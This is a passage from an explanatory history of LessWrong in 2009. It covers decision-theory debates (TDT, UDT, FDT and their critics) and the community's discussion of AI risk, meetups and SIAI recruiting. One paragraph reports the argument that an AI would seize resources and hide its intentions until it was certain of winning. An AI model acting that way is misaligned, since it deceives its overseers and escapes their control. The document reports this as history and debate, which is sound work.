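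The day after the summary appeared, a commenter, evidently Dai again, described a game that a TDT agent loses. A player submits one AI to join two TDT agents, and Omega pairs the AIs at random. The TDT agents know what the player submitted but not which opponent they face. If the player submits a CDT agent, each TDT agent reasons that cooperating earns 5 against the other TDT agent and 0 against the CDT agent, for an average of 2.5, while defecting earns only 1 because the other TDT agent would defect too. The TDT agents therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent defects and gets 6, whereas a submitted TDT agent would get only 5.

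Yudkowsky could answer that TDT was meant for problems where the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not how it decides. This defence is consistent, but it leaves many encounters between agents who know something about each other's thinking outside TDT's scope.

### What Yudkowsky could not solve

The July post gave three unsolved cases. One was a version of the mugging with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. Yudkowsky was sure that the agent should pay, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. But he couldn't derive this answer from a general rule in TDT, because by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent already knows that it won't get the million.

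Robin Hanson had suggested the next case at a meetup. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders an eighth each and keep a quarter each, so all six members of this new majority gain. Two of the agents getting an eighth can then join the four who get nothing and take a sixth each. This can continue forever, because some new majority can always do better for its members than the current division. Dai pointed out that game theorists already knew the problem as an "empty core" and that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

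The last case concerned agents who respond to each other's reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent wants to cooperate only if the other will match its choice, so each must predict the other's prediction of its own prediction, and so on without end. Two identical agents can avoid this regress by noticing that they will reach the same conclusion. Yudkowsky had no solution for agents with different choices or different reasoning.

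### Updateless decision theory

Dai's theory dealt with the first of these cases. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai described the agent as a program, S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and observations, and must return an output Y. The world is also a program, or a set of possible programs, and some of them run S along the way. The agent works out how each possible output would affect all those programs and returns the Y that maximises

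Σ P(E, if S returns Y on input X) × U(E)

where E is one way in which all the programs might run and U(E) is its value. The theory later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), because the agent never discards the possibilities that its observations seem to rule out. What it observes tells it which input it has received, and therefore which programs its output can affect.

In the mugging, suppose the agent starts with $100 and must decide what S returns on the input "tails". Omega's prediction on heads depends on what S would do on tails. If S pays, the agent ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, for an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends with $100 either way. The agent pays because the average is higher. TDT starts from what the agent knows after the toss, when it can no longer win the $10,000.

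| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | refuse | refuse | pay | pay |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | no clear answer | pay |

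A UDT agent can still learn from experience. Dai imagined an agent that draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. The best program gives 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, matching ordinary probability theory. The agent gets this result by choosing the best response to each possible history.

The theory had large gaps. Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition" that could estimate the consequences of its outputs when it could not calculate them, and that someone could translate human preferences into preferences about programs. He described both as open problems. In February 2010 he corrected a flaw in the original rule. An agent that chose its response to each input separately could fail to coordinate with copies that received different inputs, so in the new version the agent chose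 its responses to all possible inputs at once.

### The absent-minded driver

In September Dai tried UDT on a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had published in 1997. A driver comes to two intersections that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. If he continues with probability p at each, his expected payoff is

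4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Once he is on the road, the driver might reason that he is at the first intersection with some probability and at the second otherwise, and choose p again. One commenter on Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) calculated this way and got p ≈ 0.53. A driver who used that value would average about 1.28 instead of 1.33. The commenter explained that the calculation counts trips through both intersections twice, although each trip earns only one payoff. A UDT agent avoids the error by choosing its response for both intersections in advance, and it exits at each one a third of the time.

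Dai asked why professionals had preferred something more complicated. His guesses included that the simple answer was too obvious to publish and that economists weren't thinking about an AI that could choose its own decision theory. A commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, wondered whether a blog with karma was a better way to study decision theory than peer-reviewed journals.

This example only weakly supports that idea. Aumann, Hart and Perry had already concluded in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the paper Dai was discussing, that there was no paradox, and their method also accepts p = 2/3. UDT also didn't give the driver a probability of being at the first intersection, which Dai found unsatisfying. Some later writers prefer to keep such probabilities. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that a way of forming beliefs can be justified even if it works badly with a particular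 decision theory.

### Drescher, Salamon and cousin_it

Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which box B is transparent. Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the person will take that box alone, whether the box looks full or empty. In August, Drescher proposed a "metacircular" decision theory in a comment, and Yudkowsky expanded his reply into a post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). The post describes an agent that picks the action from which it can infer the best set of facts about the world.

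Anna Salamon wrote four posts on the foundations of decision theory in August and September, according to the LessWrong Wiki. She stated her diagnosis in one title, "Confusion about Newcomb is confusion about counterfactuals". CDT and TDT agents can agree on every fact about the boxes and still disagree about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Salamon also examined the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which Yudkowsky had used, and found that they still left at least three ways to answer that question.

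The user cousin_it made some of these ideas precise with computer programs. In April he considered a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither gains by switching, because the other player's program would defect against any different program. *Loebian cooperation version 2* states this result as a theorem, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had already published it in 2004. The cooperation is fragile, since one extra space in either program's code would end it.

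In July 2010, cousin_it's *AI cooperation in practice* replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs about what the other program would do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed the approach into a general framework. Its programs can cooperate with programs written differently, but never with one that defects. This is probably the best answer so far to Yudkowsky's endless regress, although it requires players to read each other's code.

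### What became of the theories

In December 2009 a critic in the thread *What’s the difference between an real artist and a poseur?* called Yudkowsky's unwritten work "vaporware". Yudkowsky replied that he had explained TDT well enough for Dai and others to understand it. The next year he published a full account, *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), in which he argued that agents following CDT or EDT would choose to imitate a TDT agent in a large class of problems if they could.

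In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combined ideas from TDT and UDT in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever that function appears.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticised functional decision theory (FDT) in 2018. In one example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. He prefers a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. Schwarz accepted that being the kind of agent FDT describes can be beneficial, but denied that this makes each of the agent's choices rational.

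William MacAskill, another philosopher, made a similar objection in 2019. In his example, a person must choose between a box with a visible bomb in it and an empty box that costs $100. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because it expected the person to pay. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb. Its defenders reply that people with this policy almost never see a bomb, and so nearly always save $100. The same argument supports paying Nesov's Omega. It is a convincing reason to adopt the policy in advance, but it doesn't show why someone who can see the bomb should still follow it.

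MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same function. He imagined a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever an ordinary one leaves it out. Yudkowsky's calculator example suggests a partial reply, because an observer who knows the convention can still learn one machine's answer from the other's. But the difficulty then is deciding how strongly an agent should connect its own choice with someone else's.

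Dai came to doubt that UDT had settled much, and argued in a 2023 post that it had made decision theory more puzzling than ever. UDT agents have preferences about how the whole world goes, so the theory has no natural place for someone who cares especially about himself. It also assumes that an agent knows its own code, which people don't. Dai also still had no satisfying answer to the kind of game from August 2009 in which a lone CDT agent does better than the TDT agents around it. FDT still had defenders in August 2025, when a LessWrong post argued that its critics often misunderstand problems like Newcomb's.

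## What did LessWrong do for AI risk in 2009, online and in person?

For its first two months, LessWrong had a rule against discussing the subject Yudkowsky cared about most. Until the end of April 2009, the About page asked users to avoid the Singularity (the expected point at which machines smarter than humans transform the world) and artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI that can handle the full range of problems people can). The page said this was to prevent "topic drift" while the community was new.

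### The ban

AI was off limits as a topic on LessWrong until May. Yudkowsky had written so much about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 that discussion on the new site could well have drifted towards it, and one user took the ban to be a response to that "posting spree". Users enforced the ban themselves. In a thread for unpopular opinions, someone listed several about AI, including a prediction that it would rely on large-scale induction, statistics and memorisation, and hardly at all on logic. Another user stopped the discussion because of the ban. The prediction was a good one, since today's leading systems learn statistically from enormous amounts of data.

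Someone asked whether the ban covered Newcomb's problem, since Omega looks a lot like a superhuman AI. In practice it didn't, and users discussed Omega throughout March and April. Anna Salamon proposed a sister site for AI, where commenters would have to know the material on LessWrong, though LessWrong commenters wouldn't need to know the AI material. Another user preferred labels on posts and comments, so that readers could hide topics they disliked.

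Users also joked about the ban. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Topic that must not be named*, they called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named" and occasionally called SIAI "The Institute that Must Not be Named".

The day after the ban ended, Paul Crowley asked in *The mind-killer* (2009) why the site had so little about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He guessed that few readers were more than 95% sure that humanity would survive the next century, and that many put the chance below 50%. He argued that anyone who cared about future generations could do nothing better than reduce the danger. His conclusion also requires that one person's efforts can change the risk by a worthwhile amount. He gave the ban as one possible reason for the lack of discussion, but AI remained a minor subject after it ended. Of roughly 700 titles on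 the LessWrong Wiki's list from the launch to the end of the year, about 20 (3%) are visibly about AI, the Singularity or SIAI. That count leaves out most of the work on decision theory, which Yudkowsky wanted for AI.

### What readers already believed

Yvain's survey, which ran around the time the ban ended, partly confirmed Crowley's guess. On average, respondents gave humanity a 73.1% chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe killing more than 90% of people. The median was 80%, so the typical respondent was worried but more hopeful than Crowley's pessimists.

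The median answer for the date of the Singularity was 2067. The mean was 9899, which Yvain blamed in *Survey Results* on one person who had answered 100,000. That answer alone can't explain the mean if many people answered. With 99 answers near 2070 and one of 100,000, the mean would be only about 3050, so there were probably other very late dates or a mistake in the data.

Of the 114 people with an opinion about the Singularity, 85 (74.6%) preferred Yudkowsky's version and 29 preferred Hanson's. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own design could overtake the rest of the world very quickly, perhaps within weeks. Hanson expected many projects to advance together and borrow each other's improvements, so none would get far ahead.

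In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued on Overcoming Bias about how fast an AI could gain power, which determines how much time people would have to correct a mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as SIAI is now called, published their posts as a book in 2013. In a 2016 exchange on the economics site Econlib, Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would have reason to improve itself, seize resources and hide its intentions until it was almost certain to win. The economist Bryan Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but sided with Hanson on the speed.

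The survey's answers on AI owe little to LessWrong. The site was two months old and had banned the subject for nearly all of that time, while the average respondent had followed the community for more than a year. Respondents had also read slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than of Hanson's, which may help explain the lopsided result.

### Should AI research go faster or slower?

In June the user cousin_it suggested in *Let's reimplement EURISKO* (2009) that readers rebuild EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had designed to improve its own rules of thumb. In thirty years, cousin_it complained, nobody had reproduced Lenat's results. He wondered whether the results were like those of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.

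Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. In the comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO*, he objected that reimplementing it would lead "only to AGI" and not to Friendly AI, his term for a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humans. He was glad that Lenat had not published the code. He wrote that programmers might make each version a little cooler than the last until one was a disaster, and that he did not know how many steps that would take.

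The user rwallace thought that fear of AI was itself dangerous, because it could hold back the smarter software people needed. Another user divided rwallace's scenario into six conditions, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 1 in 50,000. Multiplying them makes sense only if each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have come true. The user gave the lowest probability, 1%, to fear of unfriendly AI seriously disrupting progress, and 5% to a condition that would mean a large break from steady scientific progress. But if fear had already disrupted progress, such a break would be much more likely than 5%.

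rwallace made his general case in *Why safety is not safe* (2009). It opens with a story set in the year 3009, in which a librarian travels by horse and cart and never learns why an earlier civilisation disappeared. No war or plague had destroyed it. For a real example, rwallace pointed to China, whose oceangoing ships were arguably better than Europe's in the fifteenth century, but whose great fleets had vanished by the sixteenth. Europe carried on exploring. In a globalised world there might be no outsiders left to do the same, so he wanted technology to advance as fast as possible until people could settle space. He thought that human minds notice violent dangers and miss slow ones.

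One commenter replied that the two sides wanted much the same thing and disagreed about the facts. If a self-improving AI is going to determine the future, its makers must get the first one exactly right, however long that takes, but speed matters more if the risk from AI is negligible.

Much of the remaining discussion was about whether a civilisation that had run out of resources could recover. A pessimist argued that miners had already taken the minerals that people could reach without modern energy. Someone answered that the ruins of an industrial society would be better ore than any natural deposit. A sociology student gave a less than 1% chance that scarcity would halve incomes in many wealthy countries within fifty years. In his post, rwallace did not estimate how likely stagnation was, so he could not show that it was worse than the risks of hurrying.

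Roko, another frequent poster, argued in "Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation", also from June, that making humans more intelligent would make a catastrophe less likely. A commenter tended to agree but pointed out that smarter people would also be better at building dangerous AI or viruses.

People have continued to raise that objection. Several asked whether human intelligence amplification would just produce more researchers to build misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. The blogger tsvibt (2025) later defended amplification in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. The concern may be more pressing now than in 2009 because far more people work on advanced AI.

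### A plan and a paper

In October, Mitchell Porter tried to reconstruct the strategy behind SIAI's work in *How to get that Friendly Singularity* (2009). He admitted that this was his own approximation of what Yudkowsky thought. It had four steps:

1. Superhuman intelligence will arrive this century unless a technological disaster ends civilisation first. Porter himself allowed twenty years at most before the "endgame", because he expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet by then.
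2. When minds have conflicting values, the more intelligent one wins. An AI can have any goal its designers specify, just as a calculator will try to evaluate any expression, so human values survive only if the first AI to improve itself already shares them.
3. Researchers must therefore find the part of human decision-making that sets goals, and work out an ideal version of it.
4. The fastest way to do this is to build an AI whose temporary goal is to discover what humans value, and which then rewrites itself to pursue that.

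Porter noted that the temporary AI would need a few safeguards, such as one to stop it from killing everyone while studying them. This understates the difficulty, since anyone who could write those safeguards would already have solved a large part of the problem.

Porter wanted two main changes. Human neuroscientists and decision theorists should start on the third step at once, without waiting for an AI to do it. Researchers also needed a new account of consciousness, because he believed that physics in its current form left it out. The replies concentrated on consciousness and barely examined the plan for AI. One reader argued that nobody could learn what the self is by introspection. People who touch a hot dish remember feeling the burn and then pulling away, but the spinal cord moves the hand before the brain receives the pain signal. Porter answered that theories based on outside observation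 can be wrong too.

Kaj Sotala was more concerned about how Yudkowsky presented his case. Hanson and others had complained that Yudkowsky's arguments about the Singularity were spread over so many blog posts that outsiders could not evaluate them. In his November post *A Less Wrong singularity article* (2009), Sotala suggested that readers summarise the arguments in a paper of 4,000 to 12,000 words for the journal *Minds and Machines*, which had a January deadline. He set up a wiki page that anyone could edit. Carl Shulman, who worked with SIAI, told him that the institute was already writing about machine ethics, so Sotala narrowed the topic to how fast an AI could improve itself.

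A supporter who had reviewed models of the Singularity for a paper said that many of the ideas existed only as folklore. He found them awkward to cite, because outsiders would think he had invented them and insiders would think he was stealing credit. Others doubted that a crowd could do the work. One predicted that an open wiki page would kill the project through the bystander effect, in which each person leaves a task to someone else. Another asked why readers should bother if Yudkowsky didn't think it worth his own time.

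One sceptic also objected to the argument itself, and wanted proof that intelligence could grow like the number of neutrons in a nuclear reactor, where each reaction sets off more. In a reactor with multiplication factor k, each generation has k times as many neutrons as the last, so the number grows if k is above 1 and shrinks if k is below 1. With k = 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold in a hundred generations, while with k = 0.9 it almost disappears. Yudkowsky needed a comparable reason to think that each improvement to an AI would make the next one at least as large. The sceptic doubted that intelligence was this kind of quantity at all.

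### Meetups

Overcoming Bias readers had met in person before LessWrong existed. Yudkowsky announced meetups in Millbrae, near San Francisco, in February 2008, and in San Jose that October. LessWrong made it easier for others to organise meetups, because anyone with enough karma could publish an announcement.

The user taw called the first London meeting in April 2009, and Londoners met again in May and June. At the first meeting they played paranoid debating, a game in which a group tries to agree on the answer to a factual question, such as how much maize Mexico grows in a year, while one player secretly tries to mislead the others. Players have to judge each argument knowing that the person making it may be lying. Yudkowsky had brought up the game a few days earlier in "Selecting Rationalist Groups" as a possible way to test groups.

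MBlume invited readers to a meeting at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in late April. The Bay Area meetup on 12 July was advertised with Hanson, Yudkowsky and SIAI's president, Michael Vassar. By early October New York had regular meetings, and MBlume soon set up a shared calendar. AndrewH called a meeting in Auckland for 28 November. Within nine months of the launch, users had organised meetings in three countries, and none of these groups depended on Yudkowsky living nearby. The announcements described the meetings as gatherings of rationalists, not as meetings about AI, though readers in the Bay Area could talk to the people who ran SIAI.

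### Recruiting for the Singularity Institute

When Yudkowsky announced LessWrong in January, he added in a postscript that Tyler Emerson was leaving as SIAI's executive director and that Vassar was joining as president. Vassar usually lived on the East Coast but was making a short visit to the Bay Area, so Yudkowsky invited readers there who wanted to get seriously involved to contact him during the visit.

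In the last days of the ban, Salamon posted a call on LessWrong for skilled volunteers and potential interns. About fifteen users spent time that summer at a house in Santa Clara, California, working on SIAI's projects. At the end of November, Salamon announced that the institute would take new Visiting Fellows on a rolling basis. The work included decision theory, academic papers on AI risk and improvements to LessWrong's wiki. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as a visiting fellow in 2011 and became the institute's executive director before the end of that year.

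In a December thread, Yudkowsky rejected a critic's suggestion to hire people for the research itself from Google, Intel, IBM or the US military's research agency, DARPA, as "not nearly high-end enough". He said he was looking for a very small group, with winners of mathematics and programming olympiads and other exceptional people. He thought it was impossible to write a job advertisement for the skills he needed, and said LessWrong was probably the closest thing to one.

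A doctoral student who had met many olympiad stars doubted that their talent for small problems carried over to long research projects, and had met equally brilliant people at Google. Someone close to SIAI said it knew former members of the American olympiad training camps, who could recommend it as a source of speakers. Another user suggested contacting children who had scored very highly in seventh grade on the SAT, the American college entrance test, because Duke University sold their details to educational programmes.

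The critic also faulted Yudkowsky for having no relevant degree, no papers in mathematics journals and no working AI. Yudkowsky regarded academic publishing as a status game and wanted to deal with researchers who were willing to discuss a blog post. A friendlier but more damaging reply, evidently from Wei Dai, was that SIAI depended on donors, most of whom could not judge work on AI or decision theory and so had little to go on except status. Yudkowsky accepted this, but still put his book on rationality ahead of a paper on timeless decision theory.

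In late December, Yudkowsky posted an appeal on LessWrong for donations to SIAI's $100,000 challenge grant. Sponsors had promised to match other people's donations up to that amount, so SIAI would receive $200,000 if donors gave the full $100,000.

### Did the site change the debate about AI risk?

Yudkowsky was open about teaching rationality first partly for strategic reasons. In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", from March, he wrote that some good causes, including SIAI's, take more rationality than usual to appreciate, so they all gain when more people think well. In December he added that an intelligent person who read all of LessWrong should be able to see for themselves why existing AGI projects were misguided.

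The critic in the December thread asked why Yudkowsky spent most of his time blogging and writing a book if he wanted to build Friendly AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. The best answer is recruitment, and some evidence from 2009 supports it. Readers joined SIAI's summer programme, and Dai and others worked on decision theory without being employed to do so. There is much less evidence that the site persuaded the wider world.

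Some of the influence people might credit to LessWrong is also older than the site. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, the researcher Brian Tomasik recalls that he discovered Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2006 and followed SIAI from then on. He took its ideas seriously but was embarrassed to mention its name, because the word "singularity" made people suspect insanity. A rationality site that initially excluded the Singularity could avoid that reaction. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* dates from December 2008, before LessWrong opened, and a user was still linking to it in August 2025. LessWrong helped preserve such writing in its archive of old Overcoming Bias posts.

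In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel saw an intense interest in rationality as a hallmark of the community around SIAI. But he could not find a clear argument for what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", which went well beyond the claim that AGI carries risks. He knew the institute and had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject, yet a year after Sotala's proposal he still had to piece the case together himself. Goertzel disagreed with the idea, so he was not a neutral judge, but Sotala, a sympathiser, had made the same complaint.

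LessWrong also gave SIAI's critics an audience. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a 2010 post on the site, criticised how the institute presented itself. In 2014 the author added a note saying that the post had relied on an unrepresentative picture of SIAI and no longer applied to MIRI, although the concerns had been legitimate.

By October 2013, MIRI had separated its research from community building. In Open Philanthropy's *10/27/2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem of friendly AI on its own, so MIRI should do it. He planned to hold research workshops and leave as much of the community's growth as possible to the Center for Applied Rationality.
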